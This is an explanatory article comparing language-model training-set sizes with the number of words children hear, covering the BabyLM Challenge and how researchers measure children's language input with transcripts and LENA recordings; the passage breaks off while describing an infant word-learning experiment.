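# Child-scale training data for language models: how many words children hear, how the 100-million-word budget was set, and what the comparison shows

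## Why training sets are compared with what children hear

Child-scale training data is text for training a language model, in roughly the amount of language a child encounters before adolescence, which researchers commonly put at 100 million words or less. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The models behind today's chatbots learn to do this from trillions of words, while children become fluent on a tiny fraction of that. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have long argued about what the difference shows. Since 2023, some of them have also competed in the BabyLM Challenge, a recurring contest to train the best model on no more words than a child might encounter.

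### Counting a corpus

Pretraining is the main training phase of a language model, in which the model learns to predict words in a large body of text. *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes two common ways of setting this task. GPT models learn to predict the next word from the words before it. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learns to fill in words hidden at random places in a sentence. In both cases the text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use as much text as they can collect.

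*Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines a corpus as a collection of documents. Its size depends on what is counted. A word token is one occurrence of a word, and a word type is one distinct word, however often it occurs. Language models instead process subword tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks.

Byte-pair encoding is a common method for choosing these pieces. It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new symbol. For a real model, it repeats this tens of thousands of times. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) apply the method to the text "set new new renew reset renew". After eight merges, the vocabulary contains "set", "new" and "renew" as whole units, but "reset" is still built from "re" and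 "set". The text therefore has six word tokens, four word types and seven subword tokens.

(Terminology varies here. Jurafsky and Martin prefer "word instance" for a running word and keep "token" for the subword unit, while much of the literature on children and on BabyLM says "word token" for the running word.)

Model developers report tokens, whereas people who study children report words, so the difference between the two counts matters. In ordinary English they are fairly close, because most common words are single tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give an English sentence from a recipe in which 14 words become 18 subword tokens, or about 0.78 words per token. The Spanish original has 16 words and 33 tokens, or about 0.48 words per token, because the vocabulary in their example comes mostly from English text and even basic Spanish words are split.

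### The size of the data gap

The data gap is the ratio between the number of words used to train a model and the number a person has met. Two open models, meaning models whose trained weights anyone can download, give a sense of its present size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the main pretraining corpus at 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 32 trillion for the smaller. At 0.78 words per token, and with 100 million words for the child, the arithmetic is:

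- Olmo 3: 5.9 trillion tokens × 0.78 = 4.6 trillion words; 4.6 trillion ÷ 100 million = 46,000.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 trillion tokens × 0.78 = 25.7 trillion words; 25.7 trillion ÷ 100 million = 257,000.

These figures are rough because the conversion rate comes from a single English sentence, while DeepSeek's corpus contains many languages as well as mathematics and program code, for which "word" has no settled meaning. At the Spanish rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set would contain about 16 trillion words, for a ratio of 160,000. The choice of rate changes the result by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the gap.

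Other recent models fall in the same range. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens, a ratio of about 120,000. The highest ratio here is for Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in 2025. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that it was pretrained on 36 trillion multilingual tokens, roughly 280,000 times the child's total. Qwen3 8B is fairly small, so very large training sets are not limited to the largest models.

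The gap between how many words children hear and how many models are trained on was much narrower a few years ago. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) compares the 100 million words a child hears by age ten with the training sets of four well-known models. The table below adds newer models, with their token counts converted at 0.78 words per token.

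| Model | Year | Words in training | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 2018 | 1 billion | 10 |
| BERT | 2018 | 3.3 billion | 33 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 30 billion | 300 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 200 billion | 2,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 4.6 trillion | 46,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 25.7 trillion | 257,000 |

Published estimates of the gap differ partly because of this growth. Warstadt and Bowman put the gap at roughly 1,000 times a child's input, which was reasonable for the models of 2022. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put it at three or four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times). Some of the disagreement comes from error. The Transmitter compares a training corpus of more than a trillion words with a thirteen-year-old's experience and calls the ratio 1,000, but a trillion divided by 100 million is 10,000.

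Converting word counts into time requires similar care. Warstadt and Bowman equate ELMo's corpus with about 300 years of human experience and GPT-3's with 20,000 years, but these figures cannot be compared directly because the first implies a little over 3 million words a year and the second 10 million. The Transmitter's version is more consistent. To take in a trillion words by age thirteen, a baby would need to hear about 200 million a day, or about 2,000 a second without sleep. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives about 5.4 billion words a day, or more than 60,000 a second.

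### How the comparison arose

Psychologists were matching models to people's exposure to language well before language models grew so large. They worried partly that a simulation would have too little text to show how people learn, whereas the concern today is that models get too much.

Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, began by asking how children learn more words than teaching and reading seem to explain. American children in the later school years learn the meanings of some 10 to 15 new words a day, very few of them through direct teaching. Experiments suggested that a child picks up only about one word for every 20 paragraphs read, and Landauer and Dumais estimated that schoolchildren read about 50 paragraphs a day. At that rate, reading accounts for only two or three of the new words learned each day.

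Their answer was that people reading a passage also learn a great deal about words that aren't in it, because a better understanding of some words indirectly improves their understanding of related ones. To show that this could work, they used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that starts with a table of how often each word type occurs in each passage. After weighting the counts, the method compresses the table so that about 300 numbers represent each word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, even if they never appear together.

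Landauer and Dumais applied the method to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, then tested the model on 80 synonym questions from a test of English as a foreign language. The model scored 64.4 percent, while applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5 percent on the same questions. Landauer and Dumais estimated that the model also gained vocabulary, per paragraph of text, at about the rate schoolchildren do. Because the model ignored word order, the result is evidence about how word meanings are learned, but not grammar.

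To make a comparison with children, Landauer and Dumais estimated that a child reads for an average of 21 minutes a day at 165 words a minute, or about 3,500 words a day. This well-known figure covers only reading. For speech, they assumed in a footnote that a child hears 100 words a minute for 140 minutes a day over ten years, or 50 million words by the seventh grade. They put the same child's total reading at about 3.8 million words. The encyclopedia corpus was therefore close in size to their estimate of what a seventh grader had read, and less than a tenth of their estimate of what the child had heard.

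They also explained why a model should be trained on about as much text as a person encounters. Each fact about how a word is used constrains its meaning only weakly, and these constraints may have a visible effect only when thousands of them combine, so an experiment on a small invented sample could miss the effect. They also thought that a model that needed much more text than a person to reach the same score would lack something important about how people learn. Critics now make essentially the same complaint about large language models.

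Lemaire and Denhière (2008), in *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity*, made human-sized input an explicit condition for choosing a model. Assuming an hour of reading a day at 100 words a minute, they estimated that a twenty-year-old has read about 40 million words. They concluded that a realistic corpus would have tens of millions of words for an adult and several million for a child of about ten. A rival model used 300 million words, which they thought was probably too many. Their own corpus had 3.2 million words of French, drawn from children's stories, children's own writing, reading textbooks and children's encyclopedias. On a test of matching words to definitions, the model chose the right answer 53 percent of the time, the same as second-grade pupils. Both this corpus and the one in the encyclopedia study were matched to reading and did not try to reproduce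 the speech that makes up most of a young child's language.

By 2022 language models could write fluent prose and handle a good deal of grammar, but they were trained on far more words than a child hears. Warstadt and Bowman wanted to use such models in an old dispute about how much knowledge of language a child must be born with. Some linguists hold that ordinary speech contains too little evidence for certain rules of grammar, so some of this knowledge must be innate. Researchers can test this by withholding sentences from a model, which they could not do with children.

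One example concerns verbs nested several clauses deep, as in "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". A researcher can remove every sentence of this kind from the corpus, train a model on what remains, and check whether the model still recognises that "lives" is right and "live" is wrong. If it does, a learner can acquire the rule without seeing an example of that construction.

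The result applies to children only if the model's success doesn't depend on some other advantage that children lack, such as an enormous training set. Warstadt and Bowman therefore argued that models meant to inform theories of human learning should get no more language than people do. They also argued that success under these conditions is more informative than failure. Researchers can easily limit a model's text, but they can't easily give it a child's senses and conversation partners. A text-only model may fail because it lacks these, so its failure is weak evidence that grammar is innate. They acknowledged that success can show that an innate bias is unnecessary, but not that children lack one.

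The BabyLM Challenge put this programme into practice. The organisers announced it in December 2022 at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. In *Call for Papers* the following month, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. They observed that developers had put huge effort into training on ever larger corpora, but that there had been almost no progress at human-like scales. Beyond the study of children, they hoped that methods developed on small corpora would later improve large models and help with languages with little text.

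### Three questions about the comparison

People arguing about the data gap often treat three questions as one, even though the answers can differ: whether the word count is right, whether an equal count makes the comparison fair, and whether a benchmark based on that count is useful.

The 100 million figure is a round number based on estimates of how much speech surrounds a child, and it could be wrong by a wide margin. The ratio for Olmo 3 would double to 92,000 if the true figure were 50 million words, and halve to 23,000 if it were 200 million. The gap would be enormous either way, but an error of this size would matter much more for claims that a particular model was trained on as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard.

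Even with an exact count of the words children hear, a critic could still argue that a child and a model given the same number of words have not had the same evidence. Children hear intonation, see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak. A model gets punctuation and edited prose, and it has a working memory that no child has.

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues give three aims for the benchmark, a shared test with fixed rules. They want more plausible models of human language learning, quicker trials of training methods before developers apply them at full scale, and research that a university can afford. Only the first aim requires a realistic word budget and a fair comparison with children. A university group testing a new model design on 100 million words benefits from the low cost even if no child has heard exactly that many.

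## How words per hour and per year are measured

Whether the 100 million figure is right depends first on how many words a child hears in a year. Transcribing everything said near a child for that long is rarely practical, so researchers measure a sample and scale it up:

words per year = words per hour × hours per day × days per year

At 1,000 words an hour for 12 hours a day, a child hears 4.38 million words a year. Because the hourly rate and the length of the day are multiplied, a 20 percent error in either one changes the yearly total by 20 percent, and errors in the same direction compound. If both are 20 percent too high, the total is 44 percent too high.

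The hourly rate is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers have to decide whether to count only what adults say to the child, everything adults say within earshot, or speech from other children and television as well. They also have to decide what counts as a word. If they count words by the spaces between them, "wanna" is one word, but it becomes two if the transcriber writes "want to". Finally, the hours they sample have to be typical of the child's day.

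Published estimates assume 9, 12 or 14 hours a day, and using 14 instead of 9 raises the total by 56 percent. The right number depends on what the hourly rate covers. A rate measured only while the child is awake is multiplied by the child's waking hours. A rate from a recording that ran through naps is multiplied by the full length of the recording, because the naps have already lowered the rate and using only waking hours would subtract them twice.

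In *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, an Australian study, parents kept hourly diaries of each recording day. If the recorder stopped before the child fell asleep, the researchers added the family's average hourly count for the missing time. Only two families needed this adjustment.

Multiplying by the last term, 365 days, works only if the sampled days resemble the rest of the year. The number of words a child hears can differ on weekends, during illness and on days in childcare, so the recordings need to include a mixture of days.

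### One transcribed hour a month

The best-known estimates come from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who published *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* in 1995. Investigators visited 42 families once a month for three years and recorded an hour of talk at each visit. The more than 1,300 hours of audio took another four years to transcribe, code and analyse. To get daily totals, Hart and Risley extrapolated from the recorded hour to a 14-hour day. Their work became famous for the differences it reported between richer and poorer families, and later estimates still draw on its hourly rates.

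A person transcribing by hand can usually tell whether a parent is talking to the child or to someone else, and can follow speech over background noise that software can't handle. The weakness of hand transcription is the small sample. If one hour is recorded each month, it has to represent about 425 waking hours, assuming 14 a day.

Those hours were probably more talkative than average. Hart and Risley typically recorded in the early evening, when families tend to talk a lot. An investigator was also present, which may have led some parents to talk more than usual. If a family says 1,500 words an hour to a child in the early evening but averages 1,000 over the whole day, extrapolating from the evening hour gives 7.7 million words a year instead of the true 5.1 million.

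Bergelson and colleagues (2019) measured an effect of this kind directly in *Day by Day, Hour by Hour*. They counted the nouns in an hour of video and a whole day of audio for the same 44 infants at six and seven months. The audio covered about ten times as much waking time as the video but contained only two to four times as many nouns. The filmed hour therefore had about 2.5 to 5 times as many nouns as the average waking hour, and was more like the busiest hours in the audio. Scaling it up to a full day would overestimate the number of nouns by the same factor.

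This factor can't be used to correct Hart and Risley's figures, because it applies to nouns, to infants younger than most of the children they studied, and to families with a camera in the room. It does show that the choice of hour can affect a word count more than any transcription error.

Talk also comes in bursts through the day, with long silences in between. Cristia, Lavechin and colleagues (2020), in *A thorough evaluation of the Language Environment Analysis (LENA) system*, took one- and two-minute clips from long recordings of 52 children, at random or at fixed intervals, and had people mark who was speaking. About 30 percent of the clips contained no speech at all, and 71 percent of the total clip time was free of speech. An hour that a family sets aside for a visitor probably contains less silence than an average hour.

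### Whole days counted by software

LENA (Language Environment Analysis) lets researchers sample whole days without transcribing them. The child wears a small recorder in a pocket of specially made clothing. Current versions record for up to 16 hours, and software then produces an adult word count.

The software never recognises a word. It arrives at the count in three stages:

1. It measures acoustic features of the sound in short windows and divides the recording into segments of at least 0.6 seconds. It labels each segment as a male adult, a female adult, the child wearing the recorder, another child, television or other electronics, noise, overlapping sound, or silence.
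2. It compares each segment that isn't silence with its statistical model of silence. Segments that clearly differ from silence count as "near" and the others as "far". Only near segments from adults go on to the next stage.
3. A speech decoder picks out the consonants and vowels in those segments. A formula, which the developers fitted to transcribed recordings, converts them into an approximate number of words.

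The last stage is a little like estimating the number of words in a document from its number of letters. It needs no dictionary, so researchers can run LENA on languages its developers did not plan for. However, the developers built LENA with recordings of families speaking American English, and a formula fitted to one language may overcount or undercount words in another.

The count includes adults who speak clearly within about ten feet of the child, whether they are talking to the child, to each other or on the phone. It excludes other children, television, and any adult speech that the software labels as far away or overlapping with another sound.

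The main reference study for LENA, published in 2017, used recordings of 329 families in the Denver area made between 2006 and 2009. The families all spoke only English at home, and the children were all developing typically. Their mothers' education roughly matched that of the US population. The researchers randomly assigned each family a day of the month to record, so that the recordings would include both weekdays and weekends. Parents switched the recorder on when the child woke up. They took it off the child for naps, baths and car rides, but left it running nearby.

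All the families took part for six months, and a smaller group continued for another 32 months. The researchers cut every recording at 12 hours and discarded those that were too short or had technical faults. This left 3,213 recordings, or 38,556 hours, of children aged 2 to 48 months, about 30 times as much audio as Hart and Risley had. Families contributed between 1 and 39 recordings each, with an average of 9.8, so the researchers averaged each family's days first and then averaged across families. The average was 12,709 adult words a day, with a standard deviation of 4,274.

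Families with infants of two to four months averaged about 15,100 adult words a day, 19 percent more than families with older children, perhaps because young infants spend more time close to an adult. After that age, children vocalised more and took more turns in conversation as they grew, but the number of adult words around them hardly changed. Yearly estimates can therefore use the same daily figure for most of the first four years.

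### From a day to a year

Multiplying the daily mean of 12,709 words by 365 gives about 4.6 million words per year. The standard deviation measures how much families differ. If family averages follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of families lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 percent within two.

| Family average | Words per day | Words per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 4,161 | 1.5 million |
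| One below | 8,435 | 3.1 million |
| Mean | 12,709 | 4.6 million |
| One above | 16,983 | 6.2 million |
| Two above | 21,257 | 7.8 million |

The BabyLM organisers cite the Denver study for a range of "2M-7M words per year". The range runs from 1.7 standard deviations below the mean to 1.5 above, so it would cover roughly nine families in ten. It is a fair description of the spread among the Denver families, but the two ends are not the minimum and maximum.

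Part of that spread is noise, because a family's average comes from a limited number of days. In the Denver study, 52 families recorded on two consecutive days. Their average fell 12 percent, from 13,626 words on the first day to 12,006 on the second. The correlation was 0.66 between the two days and about 0.42 between recordings made one to four months apart.

A correlation of 0.42 implies that about 42% of the variance in a single day's count reflects lasting differences between families. The standard deviation for single months was about 6,000 words, so the standard deviation of the lasting differences would be roughly 3,900 words a day. A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean would be 1.8 to 7.5 million words a year, fairly close to the BabyLM range.

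The 12-hour limit, by contrast, lowers the estimate. A child who wakes at 7 a.m. and goes to bed at 9 p.m. hears two hours of evening talk that the recordings leave out. At the same hourly rate, a 14-hour day would contain 14,827 words and a year 5.4 million. These figures may be slightly too high or too low, depending on how much people talk in the last two hours.

Landauer and Dumais had no daylong recordings in 1997, but the amount of speech they assumed comes to 14,000 words a day, only 10 percent more than the Denver mean.

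### The accuracy of LENA's word counts

All of these yearly figures depend on the accuracy of LENA's counts. Its developers compared them with human counts on 70 hours of transcribed recordings and found that LENA's were 2 percent too low on average. However, they chose stretches with a lot of talk between the child and an adult, which are probably easier for the software than the rest of the day. In a separate test on two whole days, LENA's count differed from the human count by 0.4 percent on the quiet day and by 27.3 percent on the noisy one.

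*Accuracy of the Language Environment Analysis System Segmentation and Metrics* (Cristia, Bulgarelli and Bergelson, 2020) collected 33 tests from 28 articles. In the 13 tests that reported it, the correlation between LENA's adult word counts and human counts averaged 0.79. LENA is therefore fairly good at distinguishing a talkative stretch of audio from a quiet one.

LENA's totals can be wrong even when they correlate highly with human counts. If LENA doubled every count, the correlation would be perfect but the yearly total would be twice as large as it should be. Relative error matters more for a yearly estimate. It is the difference between LENA's count and the human count, as a percentage of the human count. Across 14 tests, LENA counted 13.8 percent too many words on average. When the reviewers gave more weight to tests with more audio, the excess fell to 4.5 percent.

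Individual tests varied much more, from 33 percent too few words for 18 children in France to 67 percent too many for a single Finnish child. A pilot study in Brazil, *Home language environment in relation to language outcome in Brazilian toddlers*, found strong agreement between LENA and human counts of Portuguese, but LENA tended to count too many adult words.

Lehet, Arjmandi and colleagues (2020) report one of the more demanding tests of LENA in English in *Circumspection in using automated measures*. They compared LENA's labels with those of trained listeners at every tenth of a second, using about half an hour of audio from each of 23 families. LENA correctly identified adult speech 67 percent of the time on average, ranging from 45 to 82 percent across families. It did worst when women spoke to children, labelling about 14 percent of that speech as a child's voice. Although LENA missed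 some adult speech, its word counts were on average 47 percent too high.

This result needs some caution, partly because 19 of the 23 children had hearing aids or cochlear implants, although earlier research suggests that parents speak to such children at least as clearly as to others. A bigger concern is that about 70 percent of the audio came from stretches that LENA had already marked as containing adult speech. These stretches contain most of the sounds that LENA wrongly labels as adult speech but few of the words it misses, so the error over a whole day is probably smaller than 47 percent.

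More than half of the published tests that explain how they chose their audio relied on LENA's own output, so they have the same problem. Cristia and colleagues avoided it in their evaluation by choosing clips without reference to LENA and hiding its labels from the listeners. When LENA labelled a moment as a woman speaking nearby, the listeners agreed 60 percent of the time. In another 18 percent of cases they heard no speech, and in the rest they heard overlapping speech or someone else. For men, the listeners agreed only 43 percent of the time.

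When listeners heard a woman speaking, LENA labelled only about 32 percent of that time as a woman speaking nearby and another 28 percent as overlapping sound. Its word count therefore depends on two large errors partly cancelling out, because it leaves out much real speech and includes a good deal of sound that isn't adult speech.

How well they cancel depends on the household. The review lists a 55 percent overcount for an early version of this evaluation, with a correlation of 0.75. Figures like this depend on how researchers calculate them. If they average the errors from individual clips, a clip in which LENA counts 20 words and a person counts 10 contributes an error of 100 percent, even if it adds little to the day's total. Comparing the totals for all clips usually gives a smaller error.

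Researchers also disagree about what the correct count should be. In *The Effect of LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) for Children with Hearing Loss*, Danish transcribers followed LENA's own rules, which leave out noisy and overlapping speech even if an adult could understand it. Using the software's rules to check its counts is likely to make it look accurate. The paper's justification is that children need clearer sound than adults do, so speech an adult can make out over a running tap may be of little use to a toddler. On this view, LENA's count may be closer than a full transcript to what a child can use.

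LENA's accuracy may also vary with the setting, which would distort comparisons between groups as well as totals. Noisier rooms might have made its counts less reliable, so in *When Do Caregivers Talk?* an assistant who did not know LENA's counts checked 183 five-minute blocks from homes and daycare centres. The correlation with LENA was 0.76, close to the average in the review.

The table shows what the true yearly total would be if a given error applied to all the families. Each total is the Denver mean divided by one plus the relative error.

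| If LENA's count is | True words per day | True words per year |
|---|---|---|
| 33 percent too low | 18,969 | 6.9 million |
| Exactly right | 12,709 | 4.6 million |
| 4.5 percent too high | 12,164 | 4.4 million |
| 13.8 percent too high | 11,172 | 4.1 million |
| 47 percent too high | 8,646 | 3.2 million |
| 67 percent too high | 7,610 | 2.8 million |

The extreme rows come from small or unusual samples and are unlikely to apply to hundreds of American families on average. The middle rows are more plausible and change the total by only about a tenth. The error could be much larger for any one family, so LENA is more reliable for estimating an average than for estimating how many words a particular child heard.

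### Why other estimates come out higher or lower

In 2026 the psychologist Michael Frank needed a yearly figure in order to compare children with language models, and he used transcripts instead of LENA. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, took hourly rates for 42 children from two earlier studies. One was Hart and Risley's, and the other was by Sperry and colleagues (2019). The typical rate was 1,537 words an hour, counting only speech from adults to the child. He assumed 12 waking hours a day, or about 365 hours a month:

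- 1,537 × 365 = 561,000 words a month
- 561,000 × 12 = 6.7 million words a year

The 1,537 is a geometric mean. Frank averaged the logarithms of the children's rates and converted the result back, which reduces the influence of a few very talkative families. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the ordinary average would be about 15 percent higher, or 7.8 million words a year.

Frank's spread is also multiplicative. A child one standard deviation above the typical rate hears 1.71 times as many words, and a child one standard deviation below hears the typical number divided by 1.71. The range is 3.9 to 11.5 million words a year, compared with 3.1 to 6.2 million in the Denver study. To check whether assuming a constant rate was reasonable, Frank examined four other sets of recordings, made with LENA or head-mounted cameras. He found no significant change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36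 months, which agrees with the Denver results.

An earlier set of estimates shows how much depends on assumptions. Dupoux (2018), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, put four studies on a common scale of words and hours per year. One study had reported words, another utterances, and a third both of these together with hours of speech. He filled the gaps with the following conversions:

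- **Waking time:** 9 hours a day, or 3,285 hours a year, except where a study had measured daily speaking time directly.
- **Length of a word:** 0.4 seconds.
- **Length of an utterance:** 4.43 words in better-off families and 3.47 in poorer ones.
- **Share of speech addressed to the child:** 64 percent in better-off families and 62 percent in poorer ones.

For the 13 best-off families in Hart and Risley's study, this gives 7.07 million words a year addressed to the child. Dividing by 0.64 gives 11.0 million for all speech, or about 1,220 hours of talk at 0.4 seconds a word. The assumed length of a word affects only the hours in this case, because Hart and Risley had already counted words, but the assumed waking day affects all three figures. With Hart and Risley's own 14 hours in place of 9, the same transcripts would give 11.0 million words a year addressed to the child.

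Dupoux advised readers to take the conversions with "a large grain of salt", and some of the results look doubtful. For six American families studied by Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012), he arrives at 18.2 million words and 2,023 hours of speech a year, which would require someone to be talking for 62 percent of the time the child was awake. In the clips that Cristia and colleagues sampled, there was speech only 29 percent of the time, even counting the child's own voice and television. Some of those recordings may include time when the child was asleep, but this probably does not explain the whole difference. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow recorded for one hour at a time, as Hart and Risley had, and those hours probably had more talk than the rest of the day.

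The table below compares these estimates with the Denver figure, with hourly rates calculated from the yearly totals where necessary. It also includes the other two studies that Dupoux converted. Weisleder and Fernald (2013) made daylong LENA recordings of 29 children in Spanish-speaking families in the United States, and van de Weijer (2002) recorded one Dutch infant extensively.

| Estimate | Speech counted | Sample | Words per hour | Hours per day | Words per year |
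|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver study | All clear adult speech nearby | Whole days | 1,059 | 12, naps included | 4.6 million |
| Weisleder and Fernald, in Dupoux | All speech | Whole days | 995 | 9 | 3.3 million |
| Van de Weijer, in Dupoux | All speech | Whole days, one child | – | Measured | 9.3 million |
| Frank | Addressed to the child | Transcripts from two studies | 1,537 | 12 | 6.7 million |
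| Hart and Risley's best-off families, in Dupoux | Addressed to the child | One hour a month | 2,150 | 9 | 7.1 million |
| Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow's American families, in Dupoux | All speech | One hour a month | 5,540 | 9 | 18.2 million |

Some of the disagreement between yearly estimates comes from counting a different number of hours per day. The totals for the Denver families and the families studied by Weisleder and Fernald differ by 1.3 million words a year, but their hourly rates are within about 6 percent of each other. Most of the yearly gap comes from multiplying one rate by 12 hours a day and the other by 9.

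Frank's figure and the Denver one both assume 12 hours a day, so they differ only in the hourly rate. Frank's rate counts only speech addressed to the child, so it should be lower than LENA's rate for all speech around the child, but it is 45 percent higher. If about 63 percent of adult speech is addressed to the child, as Dupoux's conversions assume, the Denver figure implies roughly 2.9 million child-addressed words a year, and Frank's estimate is about 2.3 times that.

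LENA could account for some of the difference because it discards distant and overlapping speech that a transcriber might well include, although most tests find that its total is too high. Naps explain a little more, since the Denver recordings included them. If a child napped for two hours in near silence, the 12,709 words would fall within ten hours, a rate of 1,271 an hour. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of hours, because at least one of Frank's two sources observed families for short periods when they were likely to be talking.

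A rough calculation from human judgements supports the lower hourly rate. Listeners in the evaluation by Cristia and colleagues marked women as speaking for 10 percent of the time and men for 3 percent, or 468 seconds an hour in total. At Dupoux's 0.4 seconds a word, that is 1,170 words. The families came from the United States, Canada, England and Bolivia, so they don't match the Denver sample, and the 0.4 seconds is an assumption. But the estimate uses none of LENA's labels, and it is within about 10 percent of the Denver rate.

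Rates from daylong recordings are therefore better for calculating an average over the whole year, because they include the hours when nobody is talking. Frank's higher rate may still describe the hours when a parent is attending to the child well, but multiplying it by every waking hour assumes that the whole day is like those hours.

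## Which words count, and for which child

Frank's hourly rate includes only words that adults say to the child, whereas LENA counts words from any adult speaking clearly nearby. Both are reasonable measures of how many words a child hears. The better one for setting a training budget depends on whether children learn from talk that isn't addressed to them, which researchers have debated for decades.

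### What each method includes

Hart and Risley counted the words that a child's main caregiver addressed to the child. In *Language Does Matter*, Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018) describe three definitions they used to re-examine Hart and Risley's best-known claim: speech to the child from the main caregiver, speech to the child from the main caregiver and the rest of the family, and all family talk within the child's hearing. Bunce and colleagues (*Journal of Child Language*) had people transcribe short clips from daylong recordings in five language groups, and totalled speech to the child and speech to adults separately. The table shows how these methods and LENA treat five kinds of speech.

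| Kind of speech | Hart and Risley | LENA adult word count | Sperry and colleagues, widest definition | Bunce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent talks to the child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as directed speech |
| A parent talks on the phone nearby | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as adult-directed speech |
| A brother or sister talks to the child | No | No | Yes | Yes, as directed speech |
| Television | No | No | No | No |
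| The child's own speech | No | No | No | No |

The child hears only half of a phone call, often about people and things that aren't in the room. LENA's separate count of conversational turns can also be inaccurate during a call. If a baby babbles while the parent listens to the caller, the software may record a conversation between parent and baby.

None of the four methods counts television. In *Language Matters*, Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues cite experiments in which young children learned nothing from televised speech but did learn over video chat, where the person on the screen responded to them. This is a good reason to leave television out of a toddler's total, but a weaker reason to leave it out for a ten-year-old who can follow the plot of a film.

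Counting only adults' words makes little difference for an only child at home with a parent, but it makes a large difference where children spend the day together. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that children in Shipibo-Konibo families in Peru heard 3.9 minutes of directed speech an hour, 1.8 of them from other children. They also heard 16.3 minutes of surrounding speech, 5.8 of them from other children. A count of adult words would therefore miss nearly half of the directed speech and more than a third of the surrounding speech.

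Young children seem to find other children's speech interesting. *Input to the Language Learning Infant* compared Shipibo-Konibo infants with infants in urban Switzerland. In both places, overheard speech from children held the infants' attention better than overheard speech from adults, and Swiss infants attended to child speech as much as to adult speech addressed to children. *Beyond adult speech*, a 2026 review, reports that children say common nouns such as "baby" and "ball" more slowly and at a higher pitch than adults do, even when the adults are talking to infants. But children's speech may be harder to understand, according to the same review. Later-born children may have smaller vocabularies than first-borns, although they learn certain words earlier.

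The child's own speech is a lot to leave out. Two-year-olds in the Denver study vocalised about 2,200 times a day. LENA counts any stretch without a clear pause as one vocalisation, whether it is "babababa" or "mommy I want a cookie". If the average vocalisation contained two words, these children would have said about 4,400 words a day, a third as many as the adults around them said. Leaving out the child's speech makes sense for a measure of input, since a child can't learn a new word from hearing herself say it.

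In a bilingual home, LENA adds the words of both languages together. If a child hears 4.6 million words a year, split evenly between English and Spanish, she hears 2.3 million words of English. A corpus meant to match her experience of English would be half the size of one for a child who hears the same total, all in English.

Researchers also have to decide how clear speech must be to count. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues applied several definitions of input to daylong recordings from lowland Bolivia (*Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, 2024). Including overlapping speech, background speech and vocal sounds that aren't language gave an estimate of total input four times as high as including only near and clear speech. LENA's adult word count is closer to the strict definition, so it may miss much of what a child in a crowded household can hear.

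### Whether overheard speech teaches

The best-known evidence against counting overheard speech comes from *Talking to Children Matters* (Weisleder and Fernald, 2013), which used daylong recordings of 29 children aged 19 months from low-income families. By 24 months, the children whose caregivers had spoken to them more recognised familiar words faster and used more words themselves. The amount of speech the children had only overheard was not related to either outcome.

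These correlations don't establish that directed speech caused the larger vocabularies, since parents may talk more to children who respond more. The result also doesn't rule out learning from overheard speech. Weisleder and Fernald classified the recordings in five-minute blocks by whom the adults were mainly addressing, so a block of mostly directed speech could contain remarks to other people. And if all 29 children overheard enough talk to learn the same common words from it, differences in the amount would not predict vocabulary.

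Golinkoff and colleagues think speech directed to a child is much more useful than speech she overhears, for three reasons. First, to learn from other people's conversation, a toddler has to stop what she is doing and attend to it, which toddlers find hard. Second, she has to work out what the speakers are interested in, whereas a parent talking to her usually names the thing she is already looking at. Third, adults talk differently to children. A child in a high chair who hears "Juice. You like your juice?" can see what the word refers to, but a child who overhears a discussion of politics has few clues to what the words mean. They could say at the time that, for children first learning to talk, "there are no data to suggest that overheard speech promotes language learning".

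Experiments had already shown that slightly older children, by about age two, can learn a new word by watching one person use it with another. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) points out that these experiments made the task easy. Most taught a single word, which the speaker stressed and repeated in the tone adults use with children, often while looking or pointing at the object. There was also little else in the room to distract the child. Children rarely get this much help when they overhear adults talking to each other at home.

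Foushee and Srinivasan therefore looked for words that infants had learned from ordinary life. They worked in Tenejapa, in southern Mexico, with families who speak Tseltal, a Mayan language. Mothers there carry their infants on their backs for most of the day, so the infants are present for nearly all their mothers' conversations. But ethnographers report that adults rarely speak to infants who can't yet walk.

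The first experiment tested 21 infants aged 5 to 15 months on common nouns. An infant sat on her mother's lap in front of two screens, one showing, for example, a baby and the other corn. The mother kept her eyes closed, heard a prompt through headphones and repeated it aloud. Foushee and Srinivasan measured how long the infant looked at the baby when her mother named it. They then subtracted how long she looked at the baby when her mother named the corn, so an infant who simply preferred looking at babies would score zero.

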